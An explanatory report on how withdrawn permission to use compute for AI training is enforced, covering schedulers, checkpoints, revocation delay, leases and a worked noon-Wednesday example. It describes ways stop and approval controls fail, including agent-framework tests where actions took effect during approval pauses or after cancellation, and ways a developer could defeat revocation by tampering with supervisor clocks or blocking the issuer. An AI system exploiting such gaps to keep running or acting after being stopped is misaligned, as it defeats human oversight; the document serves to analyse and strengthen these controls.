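# Enforcing the revocation of compute access for AI training

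## Training jobs and the permission to run them

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. This computing capacity, mostly chips in data centres, is called compute, and whoever runs the training needs permission to use it. The permission may come from an employer or a cloud company that rents out machines, and governments restrict who may buy or rent the most capable chips. Any of these parties can withdraw permission while training is under way.

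Revocation is the issuer's recorded decision that a permission no longer holds. The halt is the moment when the training job stops using the chips. The time between them is the revocation delay, which depends largely on where and how often the system checks permission.

### What a training run needs

Training runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Training repeats a cycle, called a step, many times. In each step, the accelerators run a batch of data through the model, measure its error, calculate how each parameter (a number that training adjusts) contributed to that error, and change the parameters slightly. A large model does not fit on one chip, so software splits the model and the data across many chips, which exchange results at every step.

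A training job ties its GPUs closely together. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which describes training a 102-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 504 Nvidia GPUs, reports that a single slow server stalls the entire job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, puts the average step at about 20 seconds. In the usual design, if one GPU fails, every GPU has to go back to the last saved copy of the model. The paper estimates that 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to recover, which leaves 44% of the time for training.

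Meta's remedy divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with its own full copy of the model, so that a failure takes out one replica while the others keep training. This makes a job harder to stop from outside. Removing one server stops a conventional job, at least until it restarts, but a job built Meta's way loses only a tenth to a twentieth of its capacity.

Few organisations let users start work on such machines directly. Instead, a user submits a job, which is one unit of work with a request for machines and time, to the cluster's scheduler. Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, allocates machines to users for a period, starts and monitors the work on them, and manages the queue of waiting jobs, according to the *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company behind Slurm. Large training jobs need all their machines at once. The scheduler on Lablup's cluster therefore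 grants a request in full or leaves it in the queue, because a job with only some of its servers would lock up as they tried to connect.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters that used Slurm to schedule jobs and had about 24,000 GPUs between them. Users submitted about 11,600 jobs a day. Each project had a GPU quota, and no job could run for more than seven days.

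The remaining requirement is storage, mainly for checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model from which training can resume. A checkpoint is much bigger than the finished model. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a full checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter. The working copy of the model takes 2 bytes, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy and two running averages kept by the optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the parameters. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 14 terabytes for each full checkpoint. Someone who wants to use the model without training it further needs only the 2-byte copy, a seventh of the total.

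Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work when something breaks. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, puts the trade-off into a formula for the minutes lost per day:

E = 1440·C/s + F·s/2 + F·A

Here s is the number of minutes between saves, C the minutes each save takes, F the number of failures per day and A the fixed time needed to restart after a failure. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the first term is the total time taken by saving each day. The second term is the work lost to failures, assuming that each failure loses half an interval's work on average. The third term does not depend on the interval, and the sum of the first two is smallest when they are equal, at s = √(2880·C/F). A job that fails twice a day and takes two and a half minutes per save loses the least time if it saves every 60 minutes.

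The Ling-1T training run saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes. Lablup's cluster saved one about every 2 hours 13 minutes for most of its run, and Meta's 100-step interval comes to roughly 33 minutes.

Checkpoints normally go to storage separate from the training machines, because a copy held only in a server's memory is lost if the server goes down. Kokolis and colleagues write that a job's checkpoints should be durable and independent of the job's lifetime. This is sensible protection against hardware faults, but it also means that ending a job leaves its checkpoints in storage.

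### From submission to completion

SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* describes how Slurm handles a job. The user submits a request that carries their numeric user ID. The central controller applies any rules the site has added, then checks that the request is valid for this user, for example that the user may use this group of machines and that the request falls within the applicable limits. This is the main permission check for the job. If the job cannot start at once, the controller confirms that it could run eventually and puts it in the queue. The user receives a job number or an error message almost immediately.

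The job is now pending, and it may stay pending for a long time on a busy cluster. When its turn comes and enough machines are free, the controller allocates them to the job. Some machines may have to boot or run a preparation script before the job can start.

The system checks the job again at launch. The controller issues a digitally signed credential that identifies the machines the job may use. A program on the first machine verifies the signature and forwards the request to the others, and each machine then checks whether anyone has cancelled the job since the controller signed the credential. SchedMD chose not to involve the controller directly in the launch, to reduce its load. The check on each machine covers only the job, and SchedMD's account of this stage mentions no new check of whether the user is still allowed on the cluster.

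Once the job is running, there are fewer checks. The scheduler ends a job that reaches its time limit. It can also end one that exhausts its project's budget of machine time, although SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes a setting called "safe" that protects a running job even if an administrator lowers the limit after it starts. When the work finishes, Slurm marks the job as completing while it cleans up the machines, and then as completed. SchedMD's *Job State Codes* also lists a REVOKED state, which concerns jobs with a sibling on another, linked cluster, not jobs whose permission has been withdrawn.

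Training a model usually involves starting the job many times. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model on 1,000 GPUs that went through 28 separate runs in ten days. Faults ended some of these runs, and engineers stopped others to change the code. Much of the restarting is automatic. Meta's clusters put a job back in the queue under the same job number if a failed health check ended it, and on Lablup's cluster the typical gap between automatic attempts was 11 minutes. The system could check permission again at each restart, but whether it does depends on whether it treats the restart as a new request or as the continuation of an old one.

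### Identity, credential and authorisation

An identity is who a party is, such as a person, a company or a project account. A credential is the evidence that party presents, such as a password, a key or a signed token. Authorisation is permission for a named party to use a named resource. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a careful record of an authorisation contains the actor, the action, the resource, the period of validity, and a marker of the state of authority under which someone issued the authorisation.

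Any of these can lapse while the others remain in force. Slurm's login tokens, for example, last half an hour by default. If a user submits a three-day job with one, the job keeps running after the token expires, as it should, because the token only proves who made the request. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* adds that where a site places its own login system in front of Slurm, that system plays no further part once a job is in the queue. Cancelling someone's credentials therefore prevents new requests in that person's name but does not withdraw permission for work the cluster has already accepted.

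*Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Austrian system, run by a handful of people, that keeps the three separate by design. One program holds identities and project memberships. Another issues an access key for each member of each project and revokes the key when the membership ends. Slurm controls the GPUs. If an administrator wants to grant or revoke a user's remote login, the request goes into an approval queue with a named approver and a reason. A separate program later carries it out on the cluster, so approving a revocation does not immediately apply it.

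The enforcement point is the component that checks permission and can refuse or stop the work. A database of permissions can be accurate without being an enforcement point. Slurm, for example, records permissions as associations, each linking a user to an account on a particular cluster. An administrator can delete an association with a single command, but by default Slurm does not require a job to have a valid one. Unless the site has turned on that requirement, the deletion may not affect which jobs run.

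### Who can withdraw permission

The organisation's own administrators have the most direct control over the machines. In Slurm, anyone with operator privileges can remove users and accounts. They usually do this for routine reasons, such as a project ending or an employee leaving.

If the organisation rents its machines, the cloud provider can withdraw them too, for example over unpaid bills. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Department of Commerce, saw rented compute as unusually well suited to public control because the provider already measures each customer's use for billing and can restrict or shut off access at any stage. By contrast, they found that the exporting country had no mechanism to influence how exported chips were used after the sale.

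They mentioned building the controls into the chip as a possible way around this, though that was still a research topic at the time. The chip licensor, who issues the licence the chip needs to work, would then also be able to withdraw permission. This would be especially relevant to stolen or smuggled chips. Someone using such chips has no account for an administrator to close and pays no provider, so the chip itself may be the only place left to enforce a revocation.

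Governments can withdraw permission from users who have paid their bills and followed the cluster's rules. Sanctions are the familiar way to do this. The United States also keeps an Entity List of parties, mostly foreign, to whom exports need a special licence. Heim and Egan proposed barring those parties from renting compute above a high threshold, and holding wider restrictions in reserve until models posed significant risks. Governments rarely control the scheduler directly, so they must order a provider or owner to act, which adds a step between the decision and the halt. A treaty body, an international agency with authority over large training runs that is so far only proposed, would add another step, since it would presumably have to work through its member states.

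The hardest reason to act on is a dangerous capability that appears during training, for instance if tests of a checkpoint show that the model can give serious help with cyberattacks. The developer might discover this and withdraw its own team's permission, or a government might intervene. An extra hour of training loses the provider an hour's rent if the customer has not paid, but it may make a dangerous model more capable. Halting the job does not delete the checkpoint in which the capability was found.

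### Noon on Wednesday

Suppose a developer is training a trillion-parameter model on 10,000 accelerators. The job is large but no longer exceptional. Wan and colleagues report on a three-month run at ByteDance that used 9,600 GPUs. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, estimated that the largest known AI data centre had the equivalent of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

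The job occupies 1,250 servers, each with eight accelerators. It saves a checkpoint at half past every hour, and each checkpoint adds about 14 terabytes to a storage system elsewhere in the building. If a training step takes 20 seconds, as on Meta's cluster, the job completes 180 steps between checkpoints.

A second job from the same developer needs the same 10,000 accelerators, so it stays in the queue until the first job releases them. The developer submitted the second job on Monday, when the permission was valid, and the scheduler checked the request and accepted it.

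One authorisation covers both jobs. At noon on Wednesday, the issuer withdraws it and records the decision. The latest checkpoint was saved at 11:30, and the next is due at 12:30. The second job is still pending, and the 10,000 accelerators are partway through a training step.

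## Why withdrawing permission does not stop the work

When the issuer records its decision at noon on Wednesday, the 10,000 accelerators continue their training step, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The training job runs in a separate system from the one that records permissions, and several more steps are needed before the chips stop.

### Revocation, cancellation, exit and halt

"Stopping a job" can refer to any of four events, each of which can happen without the next: revocation, a cancellation request, a process exit or the halt. A cancellation request is an instruction to the scheduler, or to the job's own software, to end the work. A process exit is the end of one running program on one machine. The halt comes only when everything that relied on the permission has stopped.

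Revoking a user's compute access may not lead to a request to cancel the user's jobs. In the Slurm job scheduler, account coordinators can change a user's limits and can also cancel that user's jobs, according to the Arch Linux manual page for Slurm's accounting tool. These are separate actions, and under the "safe" setting, lowering a limit does not end a running job.

A process can keep running after a user asks to cancel it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) cites a bug report about LlamaIndex, a framework for building AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out). The user cancelled a run, but the code handling it ran to completion.

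Work can also continue after one process exits. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that wraps every process of a parallel job in a supervisor program. In an early version, 15 processes of a molecular simulation kept running after an attack test killed their supervisors. They survived because the launcher ends a failed job by killing the supervisors' process groups, and Metere had put the simulation in a separate group.

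Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case in which a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token that started the work and sees the local process exit, but the work has not stopped. A queue on another system has already accepted a message from that process, and a remote worker can still act on it.

### The argument and its exceptions

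The case for expecting work to outlast its permission rests on three premises:

1. The system checks permission when a user submits a job.
2. Once it has accepted the job, the system does not check permission again.
3. A running job can create further jobs, credentials and timers.

Revocation alone therefore leaves work running. The first two premises are enough to show this, because changing a record has no effect if nothing reads it again. The third premise explains why cancelling the job may not be enough either, because people can cancel only the jobs they know about.

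Systems commonly check permission when a job is submitted. Slurm makes its main check then, and some sites check even earlier. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) describes a supercomputer whose users need a signed, time-limited certificate to reach the login machines. A job already submitted can outlast the certificate, just as it can outlast Slurm's login tokens. Metere compared 23 existing systems, including several that let AI agents launch jobs on scientific clusters, and found none that supervised a job once it was running.

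Some schedulers are exceptions. In Flux, an open-source scheduler, deleting a user normally marks the user's record as inactive. Flux Framework's *flux-account-delete-user(1)*, the manual page for the command, describes this as preventing the user from submitting or running jobs. If the scheduler applies that rule when a queued job's turn comes, it would block the developer's second job, which passed its check on Monday.

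Slurm has a different safeguard, which prevents administrators from deleting a user who has an active job and prompts them to cancel the job first. This makes running work harder to forget, but it delays revocation until the job is cancelled and depends on accurate job records. In *Weird one*, a message to the Slurm users' mailing list, Wichser (2021) reports being unable to delete a user because of an active job on a cluster that had been offline for about five years.

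The second premise, that nothing checks an accepted job again, describes a design choice. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) points to UCON, an established access-control model that allows checks to continue during use, so that a decision can change when the facts behind it change. Metere's system applies this idea to running jobs. Every tenth of a second, the supervisor checks whether its process still holds a current lease, a permission that expires unless renewed. It pauses the process if the lease has lapsed and kills it if the system has evicted the machine. On a simulation with 16 processes, this added about three seconds to start-up and did not slow the computation.

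That is far from the scale of 10,000 accelerators. In a conventional training job, pausing one process stalls all the others, so a false alarm would disrupt far more work. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that continuous checking is inherently too slow. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between checking when a workflow starts, at each access to data, and before the results go back to the user, and treats the choice as a matter of governance as well as engineering. An operator who checks only at the start is in effect allowing work to continue after permission is withdrawn.

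How much further work a job can create depends on what it can access. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that an AI agent on a cluster inherits its user's login tickets, keys and scheduler permissions, so it can submit jobs just as the user can. Zhu and Wang use "carrier" for anything that can preserve or exercise authority, including child processes, delegated credentials, queue entries, timers and webhooks (automatic calls from one service to another). If a timer resubmits a training script every night, cancelling tonight's run does not prevent tomorrow's.

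Revoking a credential has similar limits. *RFC 7009* sets out how an application can revoke a token in OAuth, a widely used system that lets applications act on a user's behalf. The server can then clean up the token and the grant behind it. But as Zhu and Wang point out, someone may already have used the token to get another one or to start a job that no longer needs it.

Some training jobs create nothing of the kind. A script with no credentials and no route to the scheduler can do little more than train a model and save checkpoints. The third premise is false for such a script, and cancelling the job ends the computation unless something outside the job restarts it.

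### The check and the use

The underlying problem is an old one in computer security. MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* defines it as a case where a program checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between and invalidate the check.

In the standard example, a program with special privileges checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to a protected one, and the program writes to the protected file instead. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) presents a method for detecting possible flaws of this type in Unix programs and reports a previously unknown flaw found with it.

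A permission can also become outdated without anyone revoking it. In an experiment in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one agent session read a file and queued a change to it for approval. A second session then obtained approval for its own change and saved a newer version. When the first session's approval came through, the system rechecked the requester, the file path, the type of operation and the version of the permission. All four passed, so it overwrote the newer file. This was a single run, but it shows that a recheck helps only if it covers whatever may have changed. The paper's remedy is to check the file's version and write the change in one indivisible operation, so that the file can't change in between.

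Checking permission once, at the start, works for a write that takes milliseconds. But a training job uses its accelerators for weeks, and even a perfect check at launch establishes only that the permission was valid then. The system therefore has to either repeat the check during the job or interrupt the job when the permission changes.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) states the general principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper applies it to recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. If a restart counts as an access, authority would have to be checked every time a training run restarts after a fault.

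"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" also advises scepticism about proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and requires systems to update remembered results whenever authority changes. A job's place in the queue is a remembered result of this kind. The scheduler accepted the developer's second job on Monday and has relied on that decision since. Under complete mediation, it could keep relying on that decision only if Wednesday's revocation updated it.

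The principle is less clear for a job that is already running, because what it requires depends on what counts as an access. If the job accesses the accelerators only once, at launch, a single check is enough, but if every training step is an access, the system would need 180 checks an hour. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a similar problem, in which an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may be very disruptive. Grace periods are a compromise, giving a job time to save its state before the scheduler kills it.

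Complete mediation also fails if there is a way around the check. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a prototype for controlling AI agents' actions and includes a test in which one path bypasses the controls. The action on that path took effect immediately, although every cryptographic check on the normal path still worked. On a cluster, an administrator could bypass the check in the same way by starting a training process directly on a server instead of through the scheduler.

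### Who loses permission

Revocation is more complicated when people have passed their permission on. A cloud provider might authorise a developer's team leader, who authorises an engineer, who authorises an automated account to submit training jobs. If the provider then revokes the team leader's permission, the engineer and the automated account may keep theirs.

Hagström and colleagues classified the possibilities in 2001. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain the classification, which has three dimensions with two options each:

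- **Propagation.** A local revocation affects only the person named. A global one also affects everyone who received permission through that person.
- **Dominance.** A weak revocation leaves in place any permission the person holds from someone else. A strong one removes that too, if the other grantor's power to revoke depends on the revoker.
- **Resilience.** A revocation by deletion removes the permission, and someone else can grant it again. A negative authorisation overrides any new grant until someone lifts it.

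This gives eight combinations, and the right one depends on the reason for revoking. Cramer and Casini give the example of an employee who moves to another position, where it makes sense to keep the permissions she granted to others. If a user has abused their rights, it makes sense to delete the permissions they granted too. A dangerous capability discovered during training would seem to call for the most far-reaching combination, a strong, global revocation that also blocks new grants. With a local revocation, the automated account could keep submitting jobs, and with a simple deletion, another manager could restore the permission.

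Cramer and Casini also find faults in the scheme. In one of their examples, A has authorised both B and C. B is about to authorise C as well, and A is about to carry out a strong, global deletion of B's rights. C keeps access if A acts first but loses it if B does, even though A also authorised C directly. The result therefore depends on who acts first, whatever A intended. They further argue that a weak revocation cannot sensibly be resilient, since it is supposed to leave other people's grants alone.

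Revoking too much can also be a problem. Zhu and Wang consider a worker program that serves two independent authorities, one of which has withdrawn permission. Shutting the program down would destroy the other authority's legitimate work. Leaving it running is safe only if it stops relying on the withdrawn permission, which someone would have to verify.

Getting all of this right determines who holds permission after the revocation. It does not end any process that is already running.

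### Stop commands in agent frameworks

In a paper published in July 2026, Khan systematically tested whether stop commands do what their names imply in six open-source agent frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Agents built with these frameworks take actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund. Khan did not test training clusters, so the figures don't show how often a training job survives an attempt to stop it.

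Khan defines a stop as a barrier with four conditions. While a run is waiting for a person's approval, no controlled action may take effect. A rejected action must never take effect. When a run resumes, each action may take effect only once. After the caller sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, no further action from that run may take effect. An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it hands an email over for delivery.

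The main tests used small programs with no language model, each written to check one control. The programs logged every action, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation. None of the six frameworks met all the conditions that applied to it.

Five of them can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only its own branch, and an action on a parallel branch took effect while the person was still deciding. Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to see when this happened. All 577 parallel actions scheduled for the same step as the pause took effect during it, but none of the 331 scheduled for later steps did.

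The cancellation tests more closely resemble stopping a job. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. In three of the five, Khan also tested tools written as code that Python can interrupt, and these stopped cleanly. LangGraph.js failed even with interruptible code. Whether a cancellation worked therefore depended on programming details that the person cancelling would not normally see. OpenAI's framework avoids one version of the problem by not allowing its built-in timeout on tools it cannot interrupt.

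Khan also ran four language models through LangGraph on three tasks, with 300 runs per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause:

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

The differences come from how often each model proposed parallel actions of the relevant kind, since every such action went through. When Khan routed the actions through an external gate, none of the 1,200 runs leaked.

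Khan chose the three tasks because they tend to provoke the failure, so the overall rate of 18% is not an estimate for ordinary use. On a separate benchmark of retail and airline customer-service tasks, the models mostly took consequential actions one at a time. All 215 cases involve approval pauses. The evidence on cancellation comes from the small test programs and a few public bug reports.

Some of these failures should be less of a problem on a cluster, because a scheduler can have the operating system kill a process and its threads, whereas the frameworks often depend on the code to cooperate. But a cluster can still confirm a cancellation in one place while work continues in another, as happened with Metere's 15 surviving processes. Khan's gate deals with this by operating where actions take effect. It is similar to a fence, a barrier at the resource that blocks anything relying on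 withdrawn authority.

### Adding up the delay

The revocation delay, from the decision to the halt, has four parts:

D = d + c + g + s

Here d is the time to deliver the decision to the enforcement point, c is the wait until it next checks, g is the grace period, and s is the time to stop the processes once the grace period ends.

The first two terms also appear in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), which calculates the maximum number of operations an AI agent can perform after someone revokes its permission. If the agent checks its permission at the time of use, the maximum is its speed multiplied by the sum of the delivery time and the checking delay. If the agent holds a credential that stays valid until it expires, the maximum is its speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. Parakhin's agents make short calls that finish by themselves, but a training job has to be stopped,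 so its delay also includes the grace period and the time to stop.

Parakhin simulated an agent performing 100 operations per unit of time. The agent performed 500 unauthorised operations when the authority sent a notice that took five units to arrive, 2,400 when the agent checked for revocation on use, and 6,000 when its credential lasted 60 units. With a credential good for only 50 operations, it performed 50. This limit does not depend on the agent's speed. A similar permission for training might cover a fixed number of steps, so faster chips would not allow more training after a revocation.

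For the job on Wednesday, suppose the cluster checks the permissions of running jobs at 15 and 45 minutes past each hour. It gives a job five minutes to save its state, then takes one minute to end the processes on all 1,250 servers. The delivery time depends on how quickly someone at the developer reads the issuer's message and updates the cluster's records. The table compares delivery times of 10 and 20 minutes.

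| | Delivered at 12:10 | Delivered at 12:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery (d) | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Wait for the next check (c) | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Grace period (g) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Stopping the processes (s) | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Revocation delay (D) | 21 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Halt | 12:21 | 12:51 |
| Accelerator-hours after noon | 3,500 | 8,500 |
| Training steps after noon, at most | 63 | 153 |

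Delivering the decision ten minutes later delays the halt by thirty minutes, because the message arrives after the 12:15 check. The job then reaches its regular 12:30 checkpoint, which includes half an hour of training without permission. In both cases, the grace period lets the job save another checkpoint before stopping. If the issuer revoked permission because the model was becoming dangerous, it might prefer no grace period. Without one, a halt before 12:30 would leave the 11:30 checkpoint as the latest.

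If the cluster never checks permission while a job is running, the job can continue after permission is withdrawn, with no fixed time limit. The next check may come when the job restarts after a fault, if the system treats the restart as a new request. Meta estimates one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which would mean about one every three hours on 10,000 if failures are proportional to the number of GPUs.

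Stopping a job can also take a long time. *Jobs of a user are stuck in Completing stage* (archisman.pathak, 2024), another message to the Slurm users' list, describes jobs that remained in the completing state for a long time. The machine responsible for them was no longer part of the cluster, and cancellation commands from both the user and Slurm's administrative account failed to clear them. In a case like this, no one can tell from the scheduler's record whether or when the processes ended.

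The calculation so far covers only the job that was running at noon. The same authorisation also covers the second job, so the halt is complete only when both have stopped. If the cluster checks only running jobs, ending the first at 12:21 frees the 10,000 accelerators the second has been waiting for, and the scheduler starts it. The next check is at 12:45, so with the same grace period and stopping time, the second job would run until 12:51.

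## Permissions that expire unless renewed

In the noon example, the job halts only after a message reaches the cluster and someone acts on it, so training continues if the message is lost. With a lease, permission ends at a set time unless the issuer renews it, so training stops if no renewal arrives.

### How a lease works

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for shared files. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server, and a copy became outdated when someone changed the original. In the proposal, the server sends a lease with each file, and nobody can change the file during the lease without the workstation's approval. In one example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program. If the user runs the program again after five seconds, the workstation uses its local copy without contacting the server. If the user runs it after the ten seconds are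 up, the workstation first has to ask the server for an extension, and it gets the new version if the program has changed.

When someone wants to change a file, the server requests approval from every workstation that holds a lease on it. If a workstation has crashed and cannot respond, the server only has to wait until that workstation's lease expires.

For files that many workstations read and few people change, Gray and Cheriton suggest that the server regularly broadcast a lease extension covering all of them, without waiting for requests. When someone wants to change a file, the server leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for its lease to expire. The server does not have to contact the leaseholders or keep a list of them.

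The issuer of compute access can revoke it by letting the lease expire. It does not have to find the training job, deliver an order or persuade the developer's staff to act. Once the longest possible term has passed, the issuer knows that nobody holds a valid lease.

However, an expired lease does not stop a running job by itself. Slurm's login tokens also expire, but jobs outlast them because nothing checks the token again. The enforcement point has to keep checking the lease while the job runs and stop the job when the lease expires. On a training cluster, the enforcement point could be a supervisor program on each server.

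### How long work can continue

Suppose a supervisor sends a request at time t₀ for a lease of length L, the issuer grants it at t₁, and the supervisor receives the reply at t₂. The issuer treats the lease as ending at t₁ + L.

If the supervisor starts counting when the reply arrives, its lease ends at t₂ + L, which is too late. The difference is usually milliseconds, but if the network delays the reply by three minutes, the job gets three extra minutes. If the supervisor counts from when it sent the request, its lease ends at t₀ + L, which can't be later than t₁ + L because the issuer cannot grant a request before the supervisor sends it. A slow network then shortens the supervisor's lease.

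The supervisor measures the term on its own clock, so the two clocks can show different times but must run at nearly the same speed. If they can drift apart by 100 parts per million, the error can reach 0.06 seconds over ten minutes and 8.6 seconds over a day. The supervisor shortens its term by at least this much.

Gray and Cheriton's formula for the useful length of a lease subtracts from its term the time needed to send and process the message that grants it, plus an allowance for clock error. If the deductions exceed the term, the holder gets no useful time. Gray and Cheriton also identify a fast clock at the issuer or a slow one at the holder as dangerous, because either lets the holder continue after the lease has ended by the issuer's clock. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals.

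If the issuer stops renewing leases at the moment of revocation, the revocation delay is at most:

D ≤ r + e + g + s

Here r is the remaining term of the most recently renewed lease and e is the clock error, while g and s are still the grace period and the stopping time. r can't exceed L, and a sufficient margin removes e. The delivery time from the earlier sum disappears only if the party that revokes permission also grants the leases. If a government revokes permission and a cloud provider grants the leases, the provider will keep renewing them until the order arrives.

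The bound also assumes that the supervisor works properly. Gray and Cheriton exclude clock failures and other faults in which a component behaves arbitrarily. A developer who controls the supervisor could slow its clock or switch it off.

### Ten minutes or a day

Suppose each of the 10,000 accelerators in the noon example has its own ten-minute lease, renewed every five minutes at staggered times. The issuer then handles about 33 renewals a second, a light load for an ordinary server.

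The issuer stops renewing leases at noon. An accelerator that renewed just before noon can work until almost 12:10, while one that was due to renew at noon can work only until 12:05. A conventional training job needs all its accelerators, so it stalls at about 12:05, when the first leases expire. If the software can regroup the remaining accelerators, some work may continue until 12:10.

The issuer can also answer renewal requests with a refusal. Each supervisor would then receive the refusal with at least five minutes left on its lease, enough for the job to save its state, so the five-minute grace period would not add to the delay. If the issuer wants no further checkpoint, the supervisors could stop the job at the first refusal, which would come within a second of noon. The lease would then set the limit only for supervisors that the refusal did not reach.

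The table compares this arrangement with more frequent renewals and with daily leases. It leaves out the time to stop the processes and any grace period after expiry.

| | Ten-minute lease, renewed every 5 minutes | Ten-minute lease, renewed every minute | One-day lease, renewed every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals per second | 33 | 167 | 0.23 |
| First leases expire | 12:05 Wednesday | 12:09 Wednesday | Midnight Wednesday |
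| Last leases expire | 12:10 Wednesday | 12:10 Wednesday | Noon Thursday |
| Accelerator-hours after noon, at most | 1,667 | 1,667 | 240,000 |
| Training steps after noon, at most | 30 | 30 | 4,320 |
| Issuer outage with no effect on the job | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 9 minutes | Up to 12 hours |

Daily leases reduce the traffic to about one renewal every four seconds, but 33 a second was already a light load. With daily leases, the job could also save 24 more hourly checkpoints after losing its permission. Gray and Cheriton found a similar pattern in file traffic recorded while someone recompiled a program. Ten-second leases cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent by 90% compared with checking at every access, and longer leases saved little more.

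The issuer could also reduce traffic by granting one lease to each of the 1,250 servers, which would require about four renewals a second. A single lease for the whole job would need only one renewal every five minutes, but stopping the job would then depend on one supervisor ending the processes on every server.

The better argument for daily leases is that they protect the job from outages.

### When the issuer is unreachable

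A supervisor that receives no answer cannot distinguish a revocation from an outage at the issuer. A six-minute outage is enough to stall a job with ten-minute leases renewed every five minutes, while a job with daily leases stalls only if the outage lasts more than 12 hours.

Problems with leases can continue after the issuer recovers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business that began late on 19 October 2025 with errors in DynamoDB, a database service. The system that manages AWS's physical servers uses leases and depended on that database. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, the system's attempts to create new leases timed out for more than two and a half hours. When the database recovered, so many lease requests had built up that new requests still timed out, and customers could not start virtual machines. Restoring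 all the leases took another three hours, and staff had to restart the lease managers to clear the queues.

Something similar could happen on the training cluster. If all 10,000 leases expired during an outage, the supervisors would request new ones as soon as the issuer returned. An issuer built for twice the normal load would need two and a half minutes to answer them, and longer if supervisors timed out and retried. A random delay before each request would spread the load.

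If the issuer crashes and loses its records of individual leases, it can still revoke permission safely. Gray and Cheriton point out that a restarted server needs only a record of the longest term it has granted, and must then wait that long. If an issuer of ten-minute leases crashes at noon, they will all have expired by 12:10.

Whether the job should stop or continue during an outage depends on which mistake would be worse. Continuing by default protects the developer from failures it did not cause. An unnecessary halt of one hour wastes 10,000 accelerator-hours. Over several weeks of training, outages are probably more common than revocations. But if the job continues whenever the issuer is unreachable, anyone who can block the connection can prevent a revocation, including a developer who wants to keep training.

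*Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) presents a design for controlling automated software builds and releases. It recommends denying access by default when the approval system is down, though organisations could configure a fallback where appropriate.

Nvidia uses a compromise for the software that lets virtual machines share its GPUs. A virtual machine borrows a licence from a server when it starts. If it fails to get one, Nvidia's documentation says, the GPU works at full capability for 20 minutes and then slows down. After 24 hours, CUDA, the software layer that programs use to compute on the GPU, stops working. This tolerates a long outage of the licence server, but an unlicensed machine can keep computing for up to a day, as it could with a daily lease. According to Nvidia, a machine that gets a licence keeps it until it shuts down, so the scheme mainly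 restricts machines when they start.

Another option is to reduce permissions instead of ending them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose giving AI agents a small permanent set of permissions and leasing them any others. When a lease expires, the agent falls back to the permanent set. The authors have not tested this scheme. Under it, a training job might lose its accelerators but keep access to its storage.

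A long lease is reasonable if the issuer is mainly worried about unpaid bills, but stopping by default makes more sense if the model may be dangerous. The supervisor can also make a false alarm less disruptive by pausing the job instead of killing it, so that training resumes where it left off when the issuer returns.

### Access tokens and continuous access evaluation

Many online services already use short-lived permissions. In OAuth, a program includes an access token with each request to a service. When the token expires, the program uses a longer-lived refresh token to get another. Avirneni recommends access tokens that last 5 to 15 minutes. The issuer revokes access by refusing to provide a new access token.

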